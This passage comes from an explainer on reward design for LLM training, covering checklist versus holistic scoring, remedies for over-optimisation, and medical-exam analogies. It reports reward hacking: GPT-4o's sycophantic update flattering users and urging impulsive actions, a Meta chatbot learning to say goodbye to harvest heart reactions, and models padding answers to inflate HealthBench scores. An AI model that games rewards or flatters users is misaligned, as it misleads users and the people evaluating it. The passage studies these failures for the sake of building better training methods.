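| Multiplier, c × (1 + h)/2 | 0.525 | 0.520 | +0.033 | +0.015 |

The sum and the multiplier score the draft without the warning slightly higher, while the gate and the product score the other draft higher. The product ranks the two correctly only because the judge marked down the draft without the warning for its padding. If the judge had rated that draft 7 instead of 5, its product score would have been higher, at 0.49 to 0.39.

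The gate doesn't depend on the overall rating, but it works only if the judge notices that the warning is missing. If the judge accepts a vague mention of "serious reactions", the padded draft gets a pass rate of 1, passes the gate and earns 0.85. Fan and Yoon's deletion test suggests that such mistakes could be common.

The gate's main drawback in training is lost signal. The weak draft would gain nothing from meeting one more light criterion, getting a better rating, or even meeting one of the two heavy criteria. If only one draft in 20 meets both heavy criteria, 66% of groups of eight drafts contain none that does. Every draft in those groups receives a reward of 0, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids much of this loss by grouping the criteria, so a response that fails one group can still get credit from the others. Another option is to adjust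 the weights to move each score towards a target, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, so that a response below a target still gets some reward for moving closer.

Multiplying the scores still rewards a weak draft for satisfying another criterion, but it cuts that reward by at least half. GRPO's normalisation would restore the overall size of the reward differences within a group, but not their proportions. For this draft, a rating point would therefore still be worth twice as much as a light criterion, whereas under the sum it is worth slightly less than one.

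These drawbacks are smaller in a revision loop, where the feedback identifies the essential criterion that the draft failed, so the model does not have to infer it from the reward. A gate on the final choice then mainly stops the system from selecting a polished draft that lacks the warning. The clinic would still need a rule for when every draft fails, such as sending the message to a doctor.

### Comparing responses in pairs

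All the rules so far start from scores on a fixed scale. Motwani and colleagues instead had the judge compare responses to the same prompt in pairs. A response's reward on each criterion is the share of the other responses it beats. Training starts with one criterion and, for stories, adds another every 100 steps, about when overall quality had begun to fall in their single-criterion runs. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

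Qwen3-4B was trained with four versions of the reward, using the untrained model as the judge. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained models' stories with the untrained model's on two sets of prompts.

| Reward in training | Win rate, FictionBench | Win rate, Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, scored | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Whole checklist, compared in pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Criteria added one at a time, scored | 55.7% | 61.4% |
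| Criteria added one at a time, compared in pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% |

For stories, most of the gain came from comparing them in pairs. With that in place, adding the criteria gradually instead of using the whole checklist from the start gained another 4.3 points on one set of prompts and 1.1 on the other. The order of the criteria had a larger effect, with win rates on Creative Writing v3 ranging from 51.4% to 72.1% across three random orders. Professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

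On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually helped more than pairwise comparison. Scoring the whole checklist improved the result by 8.3%. Adding criteria one at a time raised the improvement to 13.4%, and pairwise comparison raised it further to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so a score on a fixed scale already carries most of the information.

The full method also performed better in long training. Averaged over five runs, its win rate on FictionBench reached about 75% by step 1,300, while the win rate from scoring the whole checklist levelled off early at between 55% and 65%.

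Pairwise comparison also deals with the problem of effective weights. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently on each criterion, the rewards for every criterion are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. All criteria then have the same spread, so their nominal and effective weights match. As with normalisation, this can amplify noise, because the judge must pick a winner even when two responses are equally good. Pairwise comparison also takes a lot of compute. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so the 13 criteria that Motwani and colleagues used for HealthBench require 364 comparisons per prompt once all are active.

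The average reward in a group is now always 0.5, because every win for one response is a loss for another. The training curve therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, and designers need a separate measure of quality from the start.

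## Observations outside the laboratory

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, even though the company had several measures of quality besides its training reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

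OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the weighted mix of rewards used to train its models. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

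A new term can have this effect even if the old term's weight stays the same. Suppose a patient tells the clinic's model that they feel fine and plan to stop their tablets. A candid reply has a primary reward of 0.8 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while an agreeable reply has a primary reward of 0.6 and a 90% chance. If the clinic adds the chance of a thumbs-up to the reward with a weight of 0.6, the agreeable reply now scores higher than the candid one, at 1.14 compared with 1.10.

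OpenAI's account doesn't include weights, so we can't check whether its own rewards behaved like this. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The sycophancy appeared with the update and disappeared after the rollback, but the rollback reversed all the changes together, so the role of the new reward is OpenAI's inference.

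OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the user trial and later called this the wrong decision.

Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had added the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal to the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both the reward and the trial. The trial was therefore a poor held-out evaluation, even though its users were real.

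Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early.

### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled comparison of a similar reward at Meta. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. A third reward predicted whether a user would respond with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, and its weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned its chatbot's users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

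| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The policy learned to end conversations. With a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because a satisfying conversation leads to both a goodbye and a heart, but adding a goodbye does not make the conversation satisfying.

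The reward model predicted love reactions as intended. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not optimised for these reactions, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave them. When Meta optimised for love reactions, real users gave more of them. The failure was in treating love reactions as a measure of usefulness, so a user trial that counted only love reactions would have picked the version with the most obvious reward hacking.

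The 28% increase was also small in absolute terms, at about 280 more hearts per million messages, because users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model's scores, so they don't show that users found the replies 16% less helpful.

Unlike the composite reward R, this set-up never added its three rewards together for a single reply, because each reward had its own set of prompts. A reply therefore could not make up for being unhelpful by earning a love reaction. Helpfulness still fell as the weight on love reactions rose, which Han and colleagues attribute to the three goals sharing a limited optimisation budget.

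### Length in medical evaluation

Several of the training experiments used HealthBench to measure results, and its scoring favours long answers. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), a response's score is the points it earns as a share of the maximum. Each extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion, and it loses points only if it contains a fault listed in a criterion with negative points.

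OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges the problem. Longer answers may contain more of value, but developers can also use length to raise scores without making answers safer or more useful. OpenAI therefore began adjusting for length in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations that it released in April 2026, and extended the adjustment to the older versions:

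adjusted score = score − k × (L − 2,000)/500

Here scores run from 0 to 100, L is the length of the answer in characters, and k is the number of points deducted for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The value of k is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for its hardest questions, HealthBench Hard. OpenAI estimated these values by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, so they roughly measure how many points a model gains by writing more, though some of those points may come from useful additions.

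| Model | HealthBench score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

Adjusting for length moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. Its answers were about 1,300 characters longer than GPT-5's, which at the usual gain per character should have raised its score by about 8 points, but it scored only 1.1 points higher. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowers GPT-5.1 from 48.0 to 39.6 and GPT-5.5 from 57.2 to 51.8.

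Adjusting for length can also change which model scores higher. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9 on HealthBench, below GPT-5.5's 58.4. After the adjustment, it leads 58.3 to 56.5 because its answers average only 1,760 characters.

The Korean company NAVER developed KMed-31B from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, training it partly on checklist rewards. Its results show how much of a gain can depend on length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of score for HealthBench Hard. All four models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

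| Model | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 |

Before the length adjustment, KMed-31B leads, scoring 18.9 points above its starting model. The adjustment cuts that gain by almost two-thirds, to 6.8 points. On HealthBench Professional, where the penalty is smaller, the gain falls only from 12.3 points to 8.9. NAVER did not constrain length in training, and the model's answers to HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters. But training also included imitating another model's answers and merging several specialised models, so checklist rewards may not be the main cause of the length. At OpenAI's penalty rate for HealthBench, the extra length that Mahmoud and colleagues observed after checklist training would lower the score by about 8 points.

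A fixed rate applies equally to useful and useless paragraphs. OpenAI also estimated the rate from its own models, which may gain more or less from extra length than KMed-31B does.

Other evidence suggests that judges reward what long answers contain rather than length itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for six judges. But across whole sets of answers, those averaging about 520 characters scored 0.868 and those averaging about 230 scored 0.875. The paper explains that longer answers to a given question usually covered more criteria, while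 a wordier style did not raise scores.

If that is right, a length penalty will discourage rambling more than it discourages adding easy checklist points. On the clinic's list, a light criterion is worth 5 points out of 100. At the HealthBench rate, a 100-character sentence that satisfies it loses only 0.6 points to the penalty. The penalty would cancel the gain only if the policy used more than 800 characters to satisfy the criterion.

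The length-adjusted score can become a target too. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) instructed a company's medical system to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting filler but no clinical content. On HealthBench Professional, its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader, but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both changes could be due to chance. The shorter answers avoided about 4.7 points of length penalty. If the GPT-5.4 scores include that penalty, as the paper implies, the answers lost about 3.6 points on the criteria themselves. Some of the cuts probably removed content that the criteria rewarded.

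### Clinical examinations

Medical schools have combined checklists with overall ratings for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates perform a task at each of a series of short stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner marks a checklist and often also gives an overall rating. In 1995, a psychiatry examination at the University of Toronto scored each clinical station as the average of the two, which is the composite reward with w = 0.5.

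In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors, who each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. The experienced doctors received higher overall ratings than the other two groups but lower checklist scores.

A plausible explanation is that an experienced doctor narrows down the possibilities with a few well-chosen questions, while a checklist gives credit for every question asked. The same group later analysed filmed interviews to identify how experts' style differs from novices' (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*).

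In the 1999 result, the measure was wrong from the start, at least if experience is a fair guide to quality. This is not an example of over-optimisation, because the experienced doctors were not trying to maximise their checklist scores. But the result suggests that candidates who over-optimised, by learning to ask every listed question, would score higher while working less like experts.

Later results are more favourable to checklists. Internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years took a nine-station examination on three occasions, giving 27 stations to compare. At only one station, overall ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. A systematic review of 45 studies by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) concluded that the evidence for checklists was stronger than earlier work had suggested. Examiners agreed with one another about equally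 well using either method, although overall ratings were more consistent across stations.

Part of the problem may be the yes-or-no format. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed ultrasound scans of the heart. The checklist and the overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale, which the paper gives as a reason for the good result. The clinic's judge could similarly give partial credit for a vague warning about swelling.

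Agreement between examiners can depend more on the task than on whether they use a checklist or an overall rating. *Ready to run the wards?* assessed 24 final-year medical students on four tasks. For inserting a cannula, the correlation between examiners was 0.83 with a checklist and 0.88 with an overall rating. For taking a patient's history, the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.45. Checklist scores correlated highly with the students' assessed competence on all four tasks, while overall ratings did so on three. With so few students, the differences between the two methods are uncertain.

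A checklist used in an emergency care course performed much worse. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, it was the least reliable of three methods, and its correlation with the overall rating was only 0.19. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.27 with a separate knowledge test, while the checklist had one of 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. If the examiners had put both scores on the same scale and averaged them, the correlation with the knowledge test would still have been about 0.27, so adding the checklist would have gained nothing by this measure. However, a knowledge test covers only part of emergency care.

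Examiners also know the problem of compensation. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the concern that a candidate can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass the station. These studies of reliability do not measure how often this happens. Students change their behaviour according to how they think examiners will score them, but they get far fewer attempts than a policy trained on thousands of prompts.

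The same examiner often gives both scores, so the overall rating may partly repeat the checklist. *The risks of thoroughness* avoided this by using detailed checklists for 39 students and a single overall rating at each station for another 57.

Many medical schools use examiners' overall grades to set the checklist pass mark, rather than adding the two scores. In a method called borderline regression, they fit a straight line that relates candidates' checklist scores at a station to the examiners' overall grades. The pass mark is the checklist score predicted for a borderline grade. Suppose the pass mark is 55%, and next year's candidates all gain 10 points by asking more routine questions, without interviewing any better. If the examiners' grades stay the same, the line moves up and the pass mark becomes 65%, so the extra points don't help anyone pass. A candidate would still benefit from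 being the only one to do this.

The method works well only if the two scores broadly agree. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, by Pell, Homer and Fuller, examines cases where they disagree, as part of a wider effort to find and repair faulty stations. At the clinic, a reply with a high checklist pass rate and a low holistic score might similarly point to a fault in the checklist. Adding the two scores together would hide that fault.

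## Trials of remedies

Besides grouping criteria, adding gates or strengthening the KL penalty, designers can improve the checklist, change the judge's scores or change how the loop uses them.

### Better criteria before training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward needs to be accurate mainly among the best responses. In their model, the quality of the untrained model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward is spread in the same way but may rank the responses in the wrong order. Training with a KL penalty of strength β makes a response with reward u more likely in proportion to e^(u/β), so the expected quality after training is

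∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where g(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u.

If β is 0.1, the 10% of responses with the highest rewards get 63% of the probability after training, and the lower half get less than 1%. Expected quality is then 0.90 if the judge ranks every response correctly, almost as high if it reverses the order within the worst half, but only 0.60 if it reverses the order within the best half. With the last judge, expected quality peaks at about 0.63 when β is near 0.2 and falls back to 0.5 as β approaches 0 and the penalty disappears.

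Criteria written from the prompt alone often can't separate two strong responses. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and added criteria that separated them, including one for saying the patient needs urgent imaging. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The method repeats this step, each time comparing the two highest-scoring responses in a pool written by strong models.

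Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different versions of the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Source of the criteria | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| One pair of good responses | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
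| Four pairs of excellent responses | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from a varied pool | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the win rates, so part of those gains may reflect its own biases. HealthBench is better evidence because physicians wrote its criteria, although longer answers tend to score higher on it.

In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler criteria peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined criteria also declined, but much later. On pairs of strong responses, scores from the most refined criteria matched GPT-4.1's preference only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for criteria written from the prompt alone. Ties counted as errors, so many strong responses probably still received equal scores.

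*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a checklist by attacking it. One model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but fails the task. A judge that can't see the criteria then confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model revises the checklist, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer approves the new wording. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several in a row produce no accepted revision.

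At the clinic, an attacker might write a reply that calls tongue swelling an emergency but suggests waiting until morning. The reply would satisfy the criterion for naming the emergency, so the repaired criterion would also require telling the patient to call an ambulance immediately.

The repaired checklists picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for checklists written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing the bad response in full. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests), so the gain did not come from longer checklists.

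Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 user requests. Their checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training with these checklists raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.9% to 33.6%, while checklists written directly raised it to 30.2%. The same model's average on HealthBench-Hard rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 29.6 for the direct checklists.

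These scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether quality peaked earlier. Yang and colleagues call their evidence of reduced reward hacking indirect. The method also takes many model calls per checklist, though designers make them only once, before training. The attacker may also miss faults that a policy later finds.

### Criteria that change during training

Designers can also add criteria as new faults appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini then writes new criteria for differences that the checklist does not cover, about eight per prompt once duplicates are removed. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding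 a missing criterion therefore lowers this limit, provided the criterion is a good one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several checklists. The last three rows of the table add criteria to the human-written checklist.

| Checklist in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
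| With fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Training on the human-written checklist raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but none of this gain remained after adjusting for length. The criteria from pairs added another 8.6 points, of which 2.4 remained after the adjustment. A fixed set of general criteria did almost as well on the length-adjusted win rate and did not need the eight extra model calls per prompt at every step. The criteria from pairs had a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard.

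Some of the new criteria penalise padding directly. One requires that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". Such criteria could help correct the imbalance Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical checklists, which gave little weight to avoiding faults.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing criteria to train a model that searches the web and writes cited reports. GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's reports and their search results, then writes criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if the model starts copying passages word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise the copying. The system drops criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. The initial criteria stay throughout training, so the doctors at the clinic could include the warning about swelling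 among them.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain comes from the whole training stage, including separate rewards for searching and citing, so it doesn't measure how much the changing criteria contributed. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours.

Favouring criteria with a wide spread of scores may be risky. *Rubric Dropout* tested a rule that gave such criteria more weight, and a stronger judge scored the resulting policy slightly lower than one trained with the original weights (27.0 compared with 28.2). The criteria that currently separate responses may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. The test was a single run with a fixed checklist, whereas Shao and colleagues also add criteria to counter new tricks.

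### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the checklist as written but leaves a random subset of its criteria out of the scoring at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. The method needs no extra judge calls.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science checklists, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each policy on separate prompts and criteria, using both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. For the largest medical policy trained without dropout, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to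 44 points.

The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

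For the 8B models, dropping half the criteria reduced the average gap between the judges from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In a separate series of medical runs, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers ran the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the 23.2 achieved without dropout. In science, most of the gains for the 4B and 8B models are larger than the difference between these two runs.

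A related version, block dropout, removes similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear 12.5% of the time. If they are removed as a block, they disappear 50% of the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. However, the largest gain, for the 4B medical model, becomes a 1.1-point loss when the earlier run of each method is compared.

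Dropout can also weaken the signal from an essential criterion. Suppose one clinic reply leads another by 6 points because it includes the warning about swelling, and a third leads by 6 points because it satisfies six more light criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 3 points. The standard deviation of a lead is

√(f(1 − f)(a₁² + a₂² + …))

where f is the chance of removal and the a's are the weights of the criteria that make up the lead. This comes to 3 points for the warning but only 1.2 for the light criteria, so training gets a much noisier signal about the warning. The clinic could exempt its two heavy criteria from removal, an extension that *Rubric Dropout* suggests but did not try.

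### More judges and flatter rewards

Before checklist rewards became common, researchers tried to reduce over-optimisation by combining several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used either the lowest of the models' scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the scores differ, both rules give a response less reward than a plain average would. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models often make the same mistakes.

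Suppose three judges each have a 30% chance of accepting "serious reactions" as a warning about swelling, and the clinic gives credit only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the vague phrase passes 2.7% of the time. If they always make the same mistake, it still passes 30% of the time, and the clinic has paid for three judges instead of one. The rule also rejects more good replies. If each judge independently misses a clear warning 10% of the time, the rule rejects it 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single judge.

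Judges from different companies are more likely to make independent errors than copies of one model, but they can still share weaknesses. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained against one judge also misled GPT-4.1. *Rubric Dropout* describes its random sets of criteria as an implicit ensemble, but the same judge scores every set, so dropout can't correct a mistake the judge makes on every criterion.

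Another approach changes how much reward a given improvement earns. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the difference between a response's reward and a reference reward through an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens near the top, so a policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher. For the clinic's composite reward, such a curve could be

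S = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(R − 0.5)))

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds 0.23 to S, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.03.

The curve has no effect on a revision loop or best-of-n sampling, because S ranks drafts in the same order as R. GRPO can undo much of the curve's effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small differences in S large again. The curve works better with a method that doesn't do this, like the one Weng and colleagues used.

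Flattening the reward also weakens the signal among the best responses, where Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy matters most. Flattening therefore makes more sense when the checklist can't distinguish excellent responses from good ones than after designers have refined it to do so.

### Stopping and selecting drafts

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests a loop that keeps a rewrite only if a judge prefers it to the previous version. The same model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, criticises an answer, rewrites it and judges which version is better. The loop ends when the model prefers the old version, or after ten rounds.

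GPT-4 compared answers from a loop in which a judge had to approve each rewrite with answers from a loop that had no judge. It showed no clear preference after one or two rounds, but with more rounds it preferred the judged loop's answer up to 72.5% of the time. The fifth rewrite beat the second in 81% of comparisons in the judged loop, but in only 33% in the other loop. Some of this difference comes from selection, because the judged loop reaches a fifth rewrite only if the judge has approved all the earlier ones. People did not rate the answers, so the results show only that GPT-4 usually preferred the answers another model had selected.

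The judge became less reliable as the loop went on. It always made the same choice when it compared the original answer with the first rewrite again, in random order. Its consistency fell to 80% within four rewrites and to about 50% when the loop stopped. Each extra rewrite can damage the text, and a judge that chooses at random accepts one more on average before it rejects one. An eighth of the time, it accepts three or more.

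Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compared rules for ending a loop on 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages. Llama 3.1 8B wrote, criticised and scored the answers, rating them from 0 to 1 on measures such as relevance and support from the passages. One rule ended the loop when the drafts' meaning, measured by the distance between their numerical representations, had barely changed for two rounds. The full rule also ended it when the critic approved the answer or the quality score stopped rising.

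| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Score, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule, with the quality score | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Choose the highest-scoring round | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The full rule used fewer rounds than the other stopping rule, but it more than doubled the cost because it called the judge in every round, and it did not improve the answers. Keeping the first draft cost the least and scored highest of the practical rules, though its lead over six rounds could be due to chance. The answers were short and factual, with little to improve, so a loop may be more useful for the clinic's replies.

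The last row may overstate how much the system could gain by finding the best draft, because the same judge chose the best round and supplied its score. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's random error had a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest of the six scores would still be about 0.115 above average. Scoring the chosen drafts again with another judge would show how much of the gain is real.

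In best-of-n sampling, the equivalent decision is how many drafts to compare. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) proposes using examples with a known true score to tune how strongly to select. In the earlier example where 1% of drafts contain a phrase that earns the maximum score, the winner's quality peaks at about 22 drafts and then falls. The clinic could generate 100 replies to each of a few past messages, find the reply the judge scores highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 100, and have doctors rate those replies. It would need to repeat this after changing the model or the judge.

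### A procedure for a loop with both scores

A revision loop can combine several of these ideas. Before using it, the clinic's doctors write ten more criteria of equal weight and keep them hidden from the writer. Some of these cover faults, such as burying the main advice or making an unsupported claim. The loop then works as follows:

1. The writer drafts or revises the reply, using feedback on the original ten criteria only.
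2. A judge from a different model family scores c and h without seeing earlier drafts, scores or comments.
3. The system rejects a revision if c or h is lower than for the last accepted draft. The writer then tries again from that draft.
4. After the final round, the judge scores every accepted draft on the hidden criteria. The system returns the draft with the highest hidden score, or the earlier one if two tie.

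If no accepted draft satisfies both heavy criteria, the message goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the system chooses only among those that do.

These invented scores show five drafts, with w set to 0.7.

| Draft | c | h | R | Decision | Hidden criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.630 | Accept | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.840 | Accept | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.845 | Reject | Not scored |
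| 4, from draft 2 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.905 | Accept | 8 of 10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.940 | Accept | 6 of 10 |

Draft 2 adds the missing warning about swelling. Draft 3 satisfies one more low-weight criterion but reads worse. A loop that used only R would have kept it, because the draft's sum is slightly higher. Draft 5 satisfies the last visible criterion by adding a paragraph that pushes the emergency advice to the end and makes an unsupported claim about how soon the cough will stop. Neither visible score falls, so the system accepts it. Draft 5 does worse on the hidden criteria, so the system returns draft 4.

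The evidence for each step varies.

| Step | Closest test | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hide criteria from the writer | Lee and colleagues gave feedback on half of the criteria, and models still struggled with the rest | Inferred as a way to choose drafts |
| Score each draft afresh with another model | Pan and colleagues found that a judge without the history stayed close to human ratings | Fresh scoring tested on 23 essays; the change of model inferred |
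| Reject a revision if either score falls | Cayir and colleagues kept only the rewrites that a judge preferred | Keeping approved rewrites tested with model judges; the two-score rule inferred |
| Return the best draft on the hidden criteria | In the rice-advice experiment, a panel of models came within one round of the scientists' choice | Inferred |

Random scoring errors affect the last two steps. A judge that sometimes wrongly lowers h by a point will reject some good revisions, so the writer gets another attempt. Suppose each of the judge's verdicts on the hidden criteria has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Draft 5 would then beat draft 4 by mistake about 6% of the time, and the two would tie about 15% of the time.

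The procedure also requires many judge calls. With a separate request for each criterion, the example takes 95: 50 for the visible criteria, 5 for the overall ratings and 40 for the hidden criteria. The clinic should first check that the result is better than returning the first draft.

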